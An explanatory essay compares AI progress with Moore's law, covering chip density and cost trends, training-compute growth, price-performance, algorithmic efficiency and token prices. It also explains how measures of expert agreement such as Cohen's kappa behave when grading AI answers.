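# Does AI progress follow Moore's law, and will experts agree on whether AI answers are correct?

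## What Moore's law says, and what it means for experts to agree on an answer

Moore's law is the observation that the number of components on a computer chip doubles at a steady interval, which has been about two years since 1975. It is named after Gordon Moore, who co-founded the chip maker Intel. Strictly, the law concerns only chips, but people have long used the name for any technology that improves by regular doubling. Many now apply it to the computing power used to train AI models, the price of the models' answers, and the difficulty of the work they can do. Whether AI progresses this way is a forecasting question that measurements can mostly settle.

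A separate question is whether experts will agree more or less often about the correctness of AI answers as AI systems take on harder problems. The two questions are related because, if capability keeps doubling, AI answers will move from questions that any educated person can check to questions for specialists, and then to questions that only a handful of people in the world could check, given some weeks. The doubling time affects how soon that happens, but it doesn't determine whether experts will agree, because a more capable system also makes fewer mistakes, and experts may agree more easily on a correct answer than on a wrong one.

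### Moore's two forecasts

Moore made his first forecast while running research and development at Fairchild Semiconductor. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Moore (1965) observed that adding components to a simple chip makes each one cheaper, since the same piece of silicon in the same package holds more of them. Past some point, defects ruin too many chips and the cost per component rises again, so each year's technology has a number of components per chip that minimizes the cost of each one. Moore put that number at about 50 in 1965 and estimated that it had been doubling roughly every year. He expected it to reach 1,000 by 1970, with each component costing a tenth as much as in 1965, and 65,000 by 1975.

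Moore's original law describes the number of components on a chip at which each component costs least, so it is a claim about both density and cost. It doesn't describe the chip's speed or the most components that could fit on it. The evidence was thin. According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, a short history of the prediction, Moore drew his line through five data points from 1959 to 1964.

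Ten years later, Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, split the roughly 65,000-fold growth in components per chip since 1959 into its sources. The largest chips had grown about 20-fold in area, and finer lines and narrower gaps between them had raised density about 32-fold. Together these explain a 640-fold increase. Moore credited the remaining factor of about 100 to "circuit and device cleverness", which let engineers waste less of the surface on wiring and on the strips that isolate components.

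Moore saw no reason for chip area or line width to leave their trends soon, but he expected clever design to contribute at most another factor of four, because the best memory design of 1975 already packed its components almost as tightly as possible. He therefore predicted that doubling would slow to about once every two years by the end of the decade. His own figures support this prediction, since area and line width alone account for a little over nine doublings in sixteen years, or one every 21 months.

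Popular accounts often give the doubling time as 18 months, but neither paper contains that figure. Intel's *Press Kit* on the law says the number of transistors on a chip doubles every two years "with minimal rise in cost", which implies that the cost per transistor nearly halves in that time.

### How chips are doing in 2025 and 2026

By that standard the law is in poor shape, though how poor depends on what one counts.

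The density gains that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC reports for logic, the circuits that calculate, have shrunk. TSMC names each generation of its process after a length in nanometres (N7, N5, N3, N2), though the names no longer correspond to any dimension on the chip. N7 fit 3 times as much logic into a given area as N16, with a 10-nanometre process in between. N3 entered volume production in 2022, and an improved version, N3E, had about 1.6 times the logic density of N5. N2 entered volume production in late 2025 with up to 1.2 times the density of N3E. At that rate, logic density doubles every 7.6 years if the step from N3E took two years, or every 11.4 years if it took three. TSMC promises a further gain of a little over 20% for A14, which it plans to produce in 2028.

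Whole chips gain less density than logic alone. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC begins quietly volume production of 2nm-class chips* reports that N2 is 1.15 times as dense as N3E for a mix of half logic, 30% on-chip memory and 20% analog circuits. Memory is a large part of the reason. SRAM, the fast memory beside the logic, stores each bit in a pair of circuits that must match closely. *The Future of Memory* (2025) explains that manufacturers can no longer match them well enough at near-atomic sizes. Logic doesn't have this problem because every stage restores the signal. According to *Towards Memory Specialization* (2025), SRAM cells stopped shrinking significantly at the 7-nanometre generation. DRAM, the cheaper memory outside the processor, has cost about the same per byte for over a decade.

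The law's prediction about cost has held up less well. Tom's Hardware's *Chips aren't getting cheaper to make* reports figures that Milind Shah of Google presented at an industry conference. He found that the cost of 100 million gates, the small switching circuits that make up logic, has stayed flat or risen since TSMC's 28-nanometre process of 2012. If it had halved every two years, it would now be less than a hundredth of its 2012 level.

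It is less certain that cost per transistor is now rising. In *Foundry Economics in the AI Age*, Bajarin (2026) estimates that a billion transistors on a large AI chip cost about $5.40 on N5 and will cost around $11 on the coming A16. The estimate comes from a consultancy's unpublished model, and Bajarin himself puts more weight on the direction of the change than on the dollar figures. Reports also conflict on the price of a wafer, the disc of silicon from which a manufacturer cuts chips. Sims, in *TSMC's 2nm wafer prices hit $30,000 as SRAM yields reportedly hit 90%*, relays a report of a 66% rise over the previous generation, while PhoneArena relays one implying 10 to 20%. With 15 to 20% more transistors on each wafer, and leaving defects aside, cost per transistor would rise about 40% at the higher figure and stay nearly the same at the lower one, rather than halve.

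Growth in transistor counts per product looks stronger. Tech Briefs' *CES 2026* reports that Rubin, the newest AI processor from the American designer NVIDIA, has 336 billion transistors, compared with 208 billion for its predecessor, Blackwell. That is 1.6 times as many, so if the generation took two years, the count is doubling about every three. But NVIDIA reaches this count by joining two chips in one package, each as large as the printing equipment allows. Moore mentioned this approach in 1965, when he wrote that large systems might be cheaper to build from separately packaged parts.

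The industry also hopes to continue Moore's law by stacking components in layers. The Belgian research centre imec, in *Is Moore's law dead?*, acknowledges that the law in its traditional form may be slowing and looks to layered chips to continue it. Its May 2026 roadmap, which the newsletter Always Be Curious explains in *Decoding imec's new industry roadmap for Logic innovation* (2026), stacks transistors on top of one another from the early 2030s. The roadmap's dimensions imply that the area of a basic logic cell will shrink by a factor of about 3.2 between the N2 generation and the A3 generation, which arrives some time before 2041. At the pace of Moore's law, that reduction would take three and a half years.

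### From doubling times to yearly growth

Forecasters quote trends as doubling times, and these are easy to misread, because small differences in the interval make enormous differences in the outcome. If a quantity doubles every *d* months, it grows each year by a factor of

2^(12/*d*)

since a year contains 12/*d* doublings.

| Doubling time | Growth in one year | Growth in ten years |
|---|---|---|
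| 24 months | 1.4 times | 32 times |
| 6 months | 4 times | about 1 million times |
| 3.6 months | about 10 times | about 10 billion times |

The right-hand column also shows why very short doubling times should be extrapolated with caution. Hardly anything grows a billionfold in a decade, so a very short doubling time nearly always describes only a few years and is a poor guide to the next ten. To convert a yearly growth factor *g* to a doubling time in months, divide 12 by the base-2 logarithm of *g*.

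### Three tests for an AI trend

"AI follows Moore's law" can mean several things, and a trend may fit one meaning but not the others. It helps to ask three questions about each trend.

- **Is the growth exponential?** On a logarithmic scale, steady doubling shows up as a straight line, and a bend means that the doubling time has changed. The quantity needs a natural zero, as dollars, operations and minutes have. A percentage score on an exam can't keep doubling, whatever the system behind it does. A short series is weak evidence either way, because growth that will later level off can look exponential at the start.
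- **Is it at Moore's pace?** That means a doubling time near 24 months. A quantity that doubles every six months fails this test by being too fast, and whoever calls it Moore's law understates it badly: after four years the error is a factor of 64.
- **Does it have Moore's cause?** Moore's curve rose because components became smaller and cheaper. Other causes can draw the same curve. A company that doubles its spending on chips every year doubles its computing power every year, even if the chips never improve. The people who write its software may find ways to get the same result from less computation.

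Knowing the cause of a trend matters most for forecasting. In his 1975 paper, Moore predicted that growth would slow, even though a straight line through the data up to that year pointed to continued annual doubling. He had separated the sources of the growth and considered how much longer each could last. Spending is limited by what investors will pay, and component size by the size of atoms, so two trends with the same slope today can diverge within a few years if their causes differ.

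A single product can also improve for more than one reason. NVIDIA says Rubin's matrix-multiplication units, which handle the operation that dominates AI work, do twice as much per clock cycle as Blackwell's because it redesigned them to take in twice as much data at each step. Rubin has only 1.6 times as many transistors. Part of the improvement that a buyer experiences as Moore's law therefore comes from a change of design.

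### Who decides that an answer is correct

Trends in computing have agreed units. Correctness has none, and the way people establish it depends on the question.

Researchers usually measure AI systems with tests, and a system's score is the share of its answers that match the test's answer key. On hard questions, the person who wrote the key may be mistaken.

Some questions are checkable, meaning that a fixed procedure can replace the expert. For example, we can test whether a program sorts lists by running it on many lists, and a program can check each step of a proof written in a formal language such as Lean. The procedure may be slow to set up, and it covers only what its designers put into it, so a program that passes every test can still fail on an input that nobody tried. But two people who run the same procedure on the same answer get the same result.

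Judgment questions have no such procedure. Examples include whether a treatment plan is right for an elderly patient with three illnesses, whether a legal memo is sound, and whether a research proposal deserves funding. Only experts can grade the answers, and their opinions vary with their training, their standards, and how much time they spent. Many questions fall in between. An experiment may be able to check the answer to a chemistry problem in principle, but until someone pays for it, experts have to judge the answer.

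The simplest measure of how much experts differ is the disagreement rate, which is the chance that two experts, judging separately, give different verdicts on the same answer. They must judge separately because experts who confer, or who know what a famous colleague thinks, will differ less even if they have learned nothing more about the answer.

Raw agreement can flatter the experts, however. If two of them accept nearly everything, they will agree nearly all the time, even if neither reads a word. Statisticians correct for this with measures such as Cohen's kappa:

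kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two experts would agree if each accepted their actual share of answers but chose which ones at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Suppose two experts each judge 100 answers from a mediocre AI system and then 100 from a better one.

| | Mediocre system | Better system |
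|---|---|---|
| Both accept | 44 | 84 |
| Both reject | 44 | 4 |
| Verdicts differ | 12 | 12 |
| Disagreement rate | 12% | 12% |
| Chance agreement | 50% | 82% |
| Kappa | 0.76 | 0.33 |

With the better system, each expert accepts 90 of 100 answers, so random verdicts would agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 for two acceptances plus 0.1 × 0.1 for two rejections). The observed 88% is only slightly higher, so kappa drops by more than half, even though the experts disagree exactly as often as before. Krippendorff's alpha, a related measure that allows for more than two experts and missing verdicts, behaves the same way here. As systems improve and most answers deserve acceptance, kappa can therefore fall while the disagreement rate stays the same. Anyone betting on whether experts will "agree less" about AI answers should settle in advance which measure decides the bet.

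None of these measures shows whether the experts are right. Suppose 30 of 100 answers are wrong but convincing, and both experts accept all 100. The disagreement rate is zero, and kappa is undefined because its formula divides zero by zero. Yet each expert has accepted 30 wrong answers, errors known as false acceptances. Experts from the same field are prone to this because they learned from the same textbooks and tend to share blind spots.

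The rate at which experts disagree sets a minimum for their error rate. When two experts give opposite verdicts on an answer that is either right or wrong, one of them must be mistaken. If they disagree on 12 of 100 answers, at least 12 of their 200 verdicts are wrong, an average error rate of at least 6%. But if they never disagree, their error rate could still be anywhere from 0% to 100%. On a checkable question, an outsider can find the error rate by running the check. On a judgment question, an outsider can only ask more experts, who may share the mistake, and it isn't clear that all such questions have a single correct verdict.

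## Computing power used to train leading models

Computing power is the easiest part of AI progress for outsiders to measure, and comparisons with Moore's law usually start there. Researchers track training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. They count it in FLOPs, each of which is a single addition or multiplication. During training, computers feed the model many examples and adjust its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to improve that output. Each adjustment takes a known amount of arithmetic, so anyone who knows the model's size and how much data it processed can estimate the total.

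More training compute has generally produced better models. Developers also keep finding methods that reach the same performance with fewer operations, so capability can grow faster than compute.

### How researchers estimate training compute

Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI set out two methods in *AI and Compute* (2018), and researchers still use both. One counts the arithmetic directly:

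training compute = operations to process one example × 3 × number of examples × number of passes through the data

The factor of 3 is there because working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as much arithmetic as producing the output. The other method requires no knowledge of the model's design, only of the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed of a chip × length of the run × utilization

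Utilization is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that it achieves in practice. This fraction is well below 1 because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. Outsiders often have to guess it.

The two methods give similar estimates for AlexNet, the University of Toronto image-recognition network with which histories of the deep-learning boom usually begin. Processing one image took 0.75 billion multiplications, each paired with an addition, or 1.5 billion operations in total. AlexNet's makers went through 1.2 million training images 90 times, so the first method gives 4.9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. They reported that training took between five and six days on two graphics cards. Each card had a peak speed of 1.58 trillion operations a second, and OpenAI assumed a utilization of 33%, so the second method gives 5.0 × 10¹⁷ FLOP.

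Estimates don't always agree this well, and OpenAI aimed only to be right within a factor of two or three. An error of that size matters less than it may seem, because if compute doubles every six months, overestimating a model's compute threefold puts it less than ten months ahead of its true place on the curve. A bigger limitation is that both methods cover only the final training run and leave out earlier experiments and failed attempts, which developers seldom disclose.

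### Why the first doubling time was too short

OpenAI applied these methods to 15 well-known systems. Training compute grew 300,000-fold between AlexNet (2012) and AlphaGo Zero (2017), a DeepMind program that taught itself the board game Go. It doubled every 3.4 months, or grew roughly tenfold a year. At the pace of Moore's law, it would have grown about sixfold over the whole period. OpenAI attributed the growth mainly to researchers who kept finding ways to use more chips in parallel and were willing to pay for them. In a later addendum, OpenAI went back to 1959 and found that training compute had doubled about every two years until 2012.

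Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) repeated the exercise with 123 models in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*. They chose models that were highly cited, historically important or improved on earlier results.

| Models | Period | Doubling time | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1952 to 2010 | 21 months | 17 to 29 months |
| All but the largest | 2010 to 2022 | 5.7 months | 4.3 to 9.0 months |
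| The largest | Late 2015 to 2022 | 9.9 months | 7.7 to 17.1 months |

Before 2010, the computing power used to train leading models grew at close to the pace of Moore's law, as one would expect if research budgets stayed about the same and better computers accounted for most of the increase. After 2010 it grew more than three times as fast, though still more slowly than OpenAI had found.

The difference from OpenAI's result comes from the years after 2017 and from how one treats the largest models, not from the larger sample. When Sevilla and colleagues looked only at the 31 models in their data from AlexNet to the end of 2017, they got a doubling time of 3.7 months, which is close to OpenAI's figure. GPT-3, the biggest language model of 2020, used only about 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero had three years earlier. Someone who draws a single line through all the models therefore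 sees a trend that slowed. Sevilla and colleagues preferred to draw two lines, because they thought a few rich companies had started a separate series of expensive projects in late 2015.

Reading the data as two trend lines fits the large sums spent on some models, since AlphaGo Zero may have cost $35 million to train, but the evidence for it is fairly weak. The researchers first picked out the largest models by eye, then chose a statistical threshold to match. The ten-month doubling time is based on 16 models. They also warned that companies might not be publishing their largest models, a problem that has since become much worse.

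Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks the resources going into AI, later offered a simpler explanation, though without much confidence. In the early years, developers could increase compute quickly by adding graphics cards to small clusters. Beyond about 10²² FLOP, they needed large dedicated clusters and better hardware, which took longer to build. Epoch AI's published estimates fit this account. Google's translation system of September 2016 used about 14,000 times as much compute as AlexNet, a doubling every 3.5 months. Between that system and GPT-3, compute doubled about every eight months.

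AlphaGo Zero is a poor endpoint for a trend. Most of its computation went into simulating games to produce training data, and Epoch AI leaves it out of its trend for leading models because it distorts the curve. The current table lists it at 6.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, about 200 times less than OpenAI's 300,000-fold increase implies. The two figures may differ because only one counts the simulated games.

The 3.4-month doubling thus described about five unusual years fairly well, but it would have been a very poor forecast of later growth. If compute had kept doubling at that rate from OpenAI's figure for AlphaGo Zero, the largest training run of mid-2025 would have taken about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP. The largest known run took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, tens of thousands of times less.

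### The trend in 2026

According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard, updated in November 2026, the training compute of leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. Epoch AI's uncertainty range of four- to sixfold growth corresponds to doubling times of 6.0 to 4.6 months. Over four years, fivefold annual growth multiplies compute by 625, while Moore's law would multiply it by 4.

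These are some of the largest estimates in Epoch AI's table, with GPT-3 for comparison.

| Model | Developer | Date | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | February 2025 | 2.1 × 10²⁶ |
| Grok 3 | xAI | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ |
| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ |

From GPT-3 to Grok 4 the increase is about 1,600-fold in just over five years, a doubling every 5.8 months.

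GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, used less training compute than GPT-4.5. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* explains that earlier GPT models had each been roughly 100 times larger than the one before, and that GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP to continue this trend. A language model is first trained to predict huge amounts of text, which is called pretraining, and then trained on tasks such as solving problems and following instructions, which is called post-training. Epoch AI attributes GPT-5's lower compute to OpenAI's shift towards improving post-training, where it hadn't yet worked out how to use enormous amounts of compute productively.

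OpenAI's total use of computing power grew even though the final training run for GPT-5 was smaller than the one for GPT-4.5. Its spending on compute for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, and Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably took more compute than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included. The usual measure counts only the final run, so it showed a decline. Epoch AI also predicted that GPT-6 would use more training compute than GPT-4.5, but its published table stops in September 2025 and can't be used to confirm this.

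It is now hard to tell whether the trend continues, mainly because there is too little data. In July 2026, a year after its release, Grok 4 was still the largest training run that Epoch AI knew of. Fivefold growth would have raised the record to 2.5 × 10²⁷ by then. Perhaps nobody had trained a larger model, or someone had but didn't publish enough for an estimate. Epoch AI acknowledges in a footnote to *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that it has had little data on closed models since early 2025. The fivefold figure for 2026 is therefore closer to an extrapolation than a measurement.

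Enough hardware exists to stay on trend. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2 in Memphis, the largest known AI data centre, has the capacity of 1.5 million H100s, NVIDIA chips that each perform roughly 10¹⁵ training operations a second at peak. If the whole site spent three months training one model at a third of peak speed, the run would use about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Fivefold annual growth from Grok 4 would reach almost the same figure in November 2026.

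### Better chips, more chips and longer runs

Training compute can grow through an increase in any term of the hardware formula. Epoch AI fitted a separate trend to each of the main terms for leading models since 2018.

| Source of growth | Increase per year | Share of the growth |
|---|---|---|
| Faster chips | 1.41 times | about 27% |
| More chips | 1.69 times | about 41% |
| Longer runs | 1.53 times | about 33% |

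The shares are calculated from logarithms because the three factors multiply. The product of the factors is 3.6, somewhat below the 4.2-fold growth that Epoch AI found when it measured training compute directly. The two numbers differ because Epoch AI doesn't have all three figures for every model. Utilization may also have improved by about 10% a year, but it isn't in the table because only 22 models have usable data.

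Faster chips account for only about a quarter of the growth. They also cost more, so buyers save less than the increase in speed suggests. Price-performance takes this into account by measuring the operations per second that a chip delivers per dollar of its price. NVIDIA's GB300 is about 200 times as powerful as the company's P100, but in 2025 dollars it costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016. Epoch AI calculates that a dollar therefore buys about 37 times as much performance.

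Epoch AI finds that the price-performance of chips companies bought between 2023 and 2025 rose 49% a year (90% interval 36% to 66%), doubling about every 20 months. It rose only 6% a year until mid-2024, then nearly doubled each year as buyers moved to NVIDIA's Blackwell generation. The three-year average could easily change because it depends so heavily on one new product. Epoch AI also uses peak speeds from specification sheets, and it prices Google's and Amazon's chips at what those companies pay their manufacturing partners, which makes the chips look cheaper than they would be to an outside buyer.

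Of all the trends in this area, price-performance comes closest to the pace of Moore's law, but it probably has a different cause. According to the Google estimate in the previous section, the cost of a given number of logic gates has hardly fallen since 2012, so most of the improvement must come from using transistors better. For example, chip designers have devoted more of each chip to the matrix multiplication that AI needs. Switching to shorter, less precise numbers is another popular way to speed up a chip, but Epoch AI's measure adjusts for this by multiplying the number of operations by their length in bits.

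We can now estimate how much of the growth in training compute developers have to pay for. Suppose compute grows fivefold a year and price-performance grows 1.4-fold, near the low end of the interval. Then

5 ÷ 1.4 ≈ 3.6

so a developer must buy about 3.6 times as much chip time each year, measured in dollars. With price-performance at 1.49, the factor is 3.4. Epoch AI's own estimate is that training costs rise 3.5-fold a year, which is between the two.

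Part of this growth comes from longer training runs. Epoch AI finds that runs have lengthened 1.4-fold a year since 2020. At that rate, the remaining growth of about 2.6-fold a year has to come from spending more on the chips running at any one time. Longer runs also mean that a developer who rents chips pays for more hours, and one who owns them can't use them for other work during that time.

Over four years, better price-performance would multiply compute by about 4 and larger purchases by about 160. A developer with a fixed budget would have gotten only the fourfold increase, the same as Moore's law would have given.

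### Whether growth bought with money resembles Moore's law

Some people would say this is enough to show that AI progress doesn't follow Moore's law, because growth that comes mainly from larger budgets has a different cause from the growth Moore described, even if it doubles every two years.

Moore's law also depended on an exponential increase in research effort. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) compared the growth in chip density with the research effort behind it, measured as research spending divided by the wage of a skilled worker. Density had kept growing at about 35% a year, but sustaining that rate took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so each researcher was contributing far less to the growth rate than before.

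The reply shows that rising expenditure alone doesn't disqualify a trend. But the amounts differ so much that I think the objection mostly survives.

An 18-fold increase over four decades is about 7% a year. At a growth rate of 3.5-fold a year, training costs rise 18-fold in two years and four months.

Spending on chip research also has more lasting benefits than spending on training runs. When engineers learn to make a smaller transistor, every later chip benefits. A developer who wants to repeat a large training run has to pay for the chip time again, though less if chips have improved. Training budgets do have some lasting benefits, because demand from AI developers helps fund chip research, and engineers who have built one giant cluster know more about building the next. Still, most of the growth in training compute would stop if budgets stopped growing, while Moore's law could have continued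 for some time at a slower pace on a constant research budget.

### What could slow the trend

The length of training runs will probably stop growing first. Epoch AI argues that runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense, because a developer who waits can start with better chips and methods and may finish with a better model. On current trends, leading runs will reach that length around 2027, with a 90% interval of 2025 to 2029. If nothing replaced this source of growth, the fivefold annual increase in computing power would fall to about 3.6-fold, a doubling every six and a half months. Developers could make up the difference with more chips if they can get and power them.

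Electricity supply hasn't stopped AI companies from expanding so far. OpenAI's data centre capacity tripled in both 2024 and 2025, from 0.2 to 1.9 gigawatts, according to company disclosures reported by Epoch AI. A gigawatt is enough for roughly a million American homes, and Epoch AI's *AI data centers* compares AI's worldwide power use to that of New York State. Companies can build a gigawatt-scale site in about two years. The computing capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, by Epoch AI's count. The next doubling looks slower. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to reach the equivalent of 3.7 million H100 chips by January 2028, which would be a doubling in about 11 months from Colossus 2, unless another site gets there first.

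Growth in the supply of AI chips has already slowed. The computing power of all the AI chips sold in a quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 but has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. There are signs of a further slowdown, but they aren't statistically significant and may reflect a lull before NVIDIA's Rubin chips arrive. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* identifies the bottlenecks in 2025 as advanced packaging, which joins the parts of a chip together, and high-bandwidth memory, the stacks of DRAM that sit beside the processor. Production of the processors themselves was not a bottleneck.

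Developers also have to divide their chips between training models and serving customers. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* summarizes a May 2026 analysis which found that demand for AI output appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce it. A developer short of chips may prefer to serve paying users instead of training a larger model.

Capital is the most serious limit. Josh You estimates in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* that OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15 to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. Their compute can grow faster than the world's total for a while as they take a larger share of it. If they started at 20% and quadrupled their compute every year while the total tripled, they would have about 40% after two and a half years and more than 80% after five. From then on, their compute could grow only about as fast as the total.

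Sustaining fourfold growth at that point would require the industry to more than double its capital spending every year, even with better chips. You estimates this spending at close to $1 trillion in 2026, or nearly 1% of the world's economic output, and thinks such growth would be feasible only if AI dramatically sped up the economy. In June 2026, Epoch AI projected that the combined capital spending of the largest buyers (Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle) would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter, after which they would have to borrow, raise money or draw on savings.

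Others, including You's employer, Epoch AI, expect growth to continue for longer. Epoch AI writes on its dashboard that the trends in compute, cost and power seem set to continue through 2030. The two positions are less opposed than they look, because a developer can keep enlarging its biggest training run for some time by giving it a larger share of its chips. Revenue growth also lends some support to the longer forecast. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and Epoch AI estimates that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

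Forecasts of a slowdown also have a poor record. In a report cited by Sevilla and colleagues, Lohn and Musser argued in early 2022 that the growth in compute was unsustainable and might already be slowing. They extrapolated from OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling time and were right that such fast growth couldn't last. But training compute grew 200-fold between Google's PaLM, the largest model in Epoch AI's table in April 2022, and Grok 4, doubling about every five months.

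The trend's past success is weaker evidence that it will continue than it was in 2018, because spending has much less room to grow. That year, OpenAI argued that absolute limits were far away, since the largest training runs used hardware worth a few million dollars while the world spent $1 trillion a year on all hardware. Eight years later, AI alone accounts for nearly that much. In You's view, progress is unlikely to stop abruptly, because companies that stop increasing their spending would still add chips every year, and the chips would still improve. But if training budgets levelled off and runs stopped getting longer, compute would grow only as fast as price-performance, by a factor of 1.4 to 1.5 a year, which is roughly the pace of Moore's law.

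## Falling cost of a fixed level of AI performance

Moore forecast that the cost per component would fall tenfold from 1965 to 1970, equivalent to halving every 18 months. The closest parallel in AI is the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance, such as a given score on an exam. This cost can fall even while developers spend more each year on their best models, because those models keep getting better.

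The cost of a fixed level of AI performance can be measured by the computation needed to train a model that reaches that level, the price of the text such a model produces, or the total cost of completing a task. These three measures have fallen at very different rates.

### Computation needed for training

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, measured how much less computation later researchers needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition network. AlexNet's five best guesses included the right label for 79.1% of test images. Hernandez and Brown trained newer networks from scratch, mostly from public code, and counted the operations each one needed to reach that accuracy.

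By 2019 the most efficient network, EfficientNet-b0, needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet to train to the same accuracy, a halving about every 16 months. Moore's law would have given a factor of 11 over the same seven years. EfficientNet-b0 needed 22 times fewer passes through the training images than AlexNet and half as much arithmetic per pass. GoogLeNet, an earlier record-holder, needed 11 times fewer passes than AlexNet but more than twice as much arithmetic per pass.

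The 44-fold figure depends partly on how long AlexNet's makers trained it. The network had reached 78.8% after 62 of its 90 passes, and if they had stopped there, the gain would have been 30-fold, still well above Moore's law. Hernandez and Brown also smoothed the schedule that sets how strongly each training step changes a network, which often raised the measured efficiency of newer networks two- to fourfold.

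Better algorithms have improved other kinds of software just as steadily. Hernandez and Brown report that commercial programs for mixed-integer programming, which search for the best plan under a set of constraints, became twice as fast every 13 months for 21 years on fixed hardware. The benchmark's designer headed a company that sells these programs, so he had an incentive to show large gains.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates, from more than 200 published results from 2012 to 2023, that the compute needed to train a model to predict text equally well halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. This means the compute needed fell by a factor of about 2.8 each year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3. If the price-performance of chips also improves 1.4-fold a year, the dollar cost of training to a fixed level falls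 about fourfold a year.

Other estimates for language models go as high as about sixtyfold a year. Some of the spread probably comes from differences in how performance is measured. Ho and colleagues looked only at pre-training and at how well a model predicts text. An estimate based on exam scores would also include gains from better post-training, from training data that resembles the exams, and from training small models on the output of larger ones, which is cheap once somebody else has paid for the larger model.

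The level of performance chosen also matters, perhaps more. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), by Hans Gundlach and co-authors, compared modern methods with the LSTM, an older design that reads text one word at a time. For the performance a modern model reaches with 10¹⁵ operations, all the innovations they tested reduced the computation needed by a factor of only 7.9. At 10¹⁶ operations, the reduction could be as little as 20-fold, less than the improvement in hardware over the period. By contrast, if the computation needed had halved every eight months from 2012 to 2023, efficiency would have risen about 90,000-fold. Gundlach and co-authors attribute the gap to scale, because the new methods save little computation in small training runs but an enormous amount in large ones.

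This makes the usual formula for algorithmic progress misleading. Researchers commonly assume

capability = *A* × *T*

where *T* is training compute and *A* is the quality of the algorithms, and they calculate *A* as whatever *T* leaves unexplained. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that this formula is wrong and offers an extreme alternative:

capability = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*

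Suppose *T* is 100. Raising *A* from 10 to 50 multiplies capability by five, from 1,000 to 5,000, but raising *A* from 100 to 1,000 has no effect until the developer buys more compute. If this is even roughly right, a university with a fixed budget gains much less from new algorithms than a company whose budget keeps growing. The gains from Moore's law were spread more evenly, since anyone who bought a chip got the cheaper components.

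*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* also raises another interpretation of the result, that researchers may have found methods that favour large scale because they kept working at larger scales. If so, a field short of compute might have found methods that suit small scales instead.

Training efficiency has mixed results on the three tests. In image recognition the gains were surprisingly regular, and the compute needed halved every 16 months, a little faster than Moore's pace. In language the estimated pace is about three times Moore's, but it is doubtful whether the growth is exponential. Gundlach and co-authors estimate that the move from the LSTM to the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, accounts for 72% of the gains at 2023 levels of compute, measured on a logarithmic scale. Most of the rest came from a better division of compute between the size of a model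 and the amount of text it reads. Two large steps can average out to a fast rate of improvement, but that average is little help in predicting when the next step will come.

These gains also have a different cause from Moore's law, since they come from better methods and would exist even if chips had not improved. They most resemble the "cleverness" that Moore identified in 1975 as a separate source of chip progress and expected to run out first.

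### Price per token

Developers charge business customers by the token, a chunk of text that is usually a short word or a few letters. Epoch AI used six benchmarks, or standard tests, to track the price of a fixed level of performance. For each chosen score, it found the cheapest model at each date that scored at least that high. These are the models it found for GPT-4's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions on which guessing scores 25%.

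| Date | Cheapest model | Score | Price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 33% | $37.50 |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | $15.00 |
| February 2024 | Mistral Large | 36% | $6.00 |
| March 2024 | Claude 3 Haiku | 33% | $0.50 |
| May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 39% | $0.13 |
| December 2024 | Phi 4 | 53% | $0.12 |

The price fell about 310-fold in 21 months. That is a 27-fold fall per year when calculated from the first and last rows, or 40-fold from the line Epoch AI fitted through all six. Nearly all of the fall came in the first 14 months. The price hardly changed after that, although the cheapest model became much better.

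Across all benchmarks and scores, Epoch AI found that prices fell between 9- and 900-fold a year, with a median of 50-fold. The highest rates come from short periods. For example, the price of matching Claude 3.5 Sonnet on GPQA Diamond fell from $6.00 to $0.18 in under eight months, a 33-fold drop, or about 260-fold at an annual rate. The data end in February 2025, and Epoch AI was unsure that the fastest falls would continue. Rates measured over longer periods are lower. According to Stanford's AI Index, as quoted in PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price*, the price of GPT-3.5-level performance fell from $20 to $0.07 between November 2022 and October 2024. That is about 19-fold a year.

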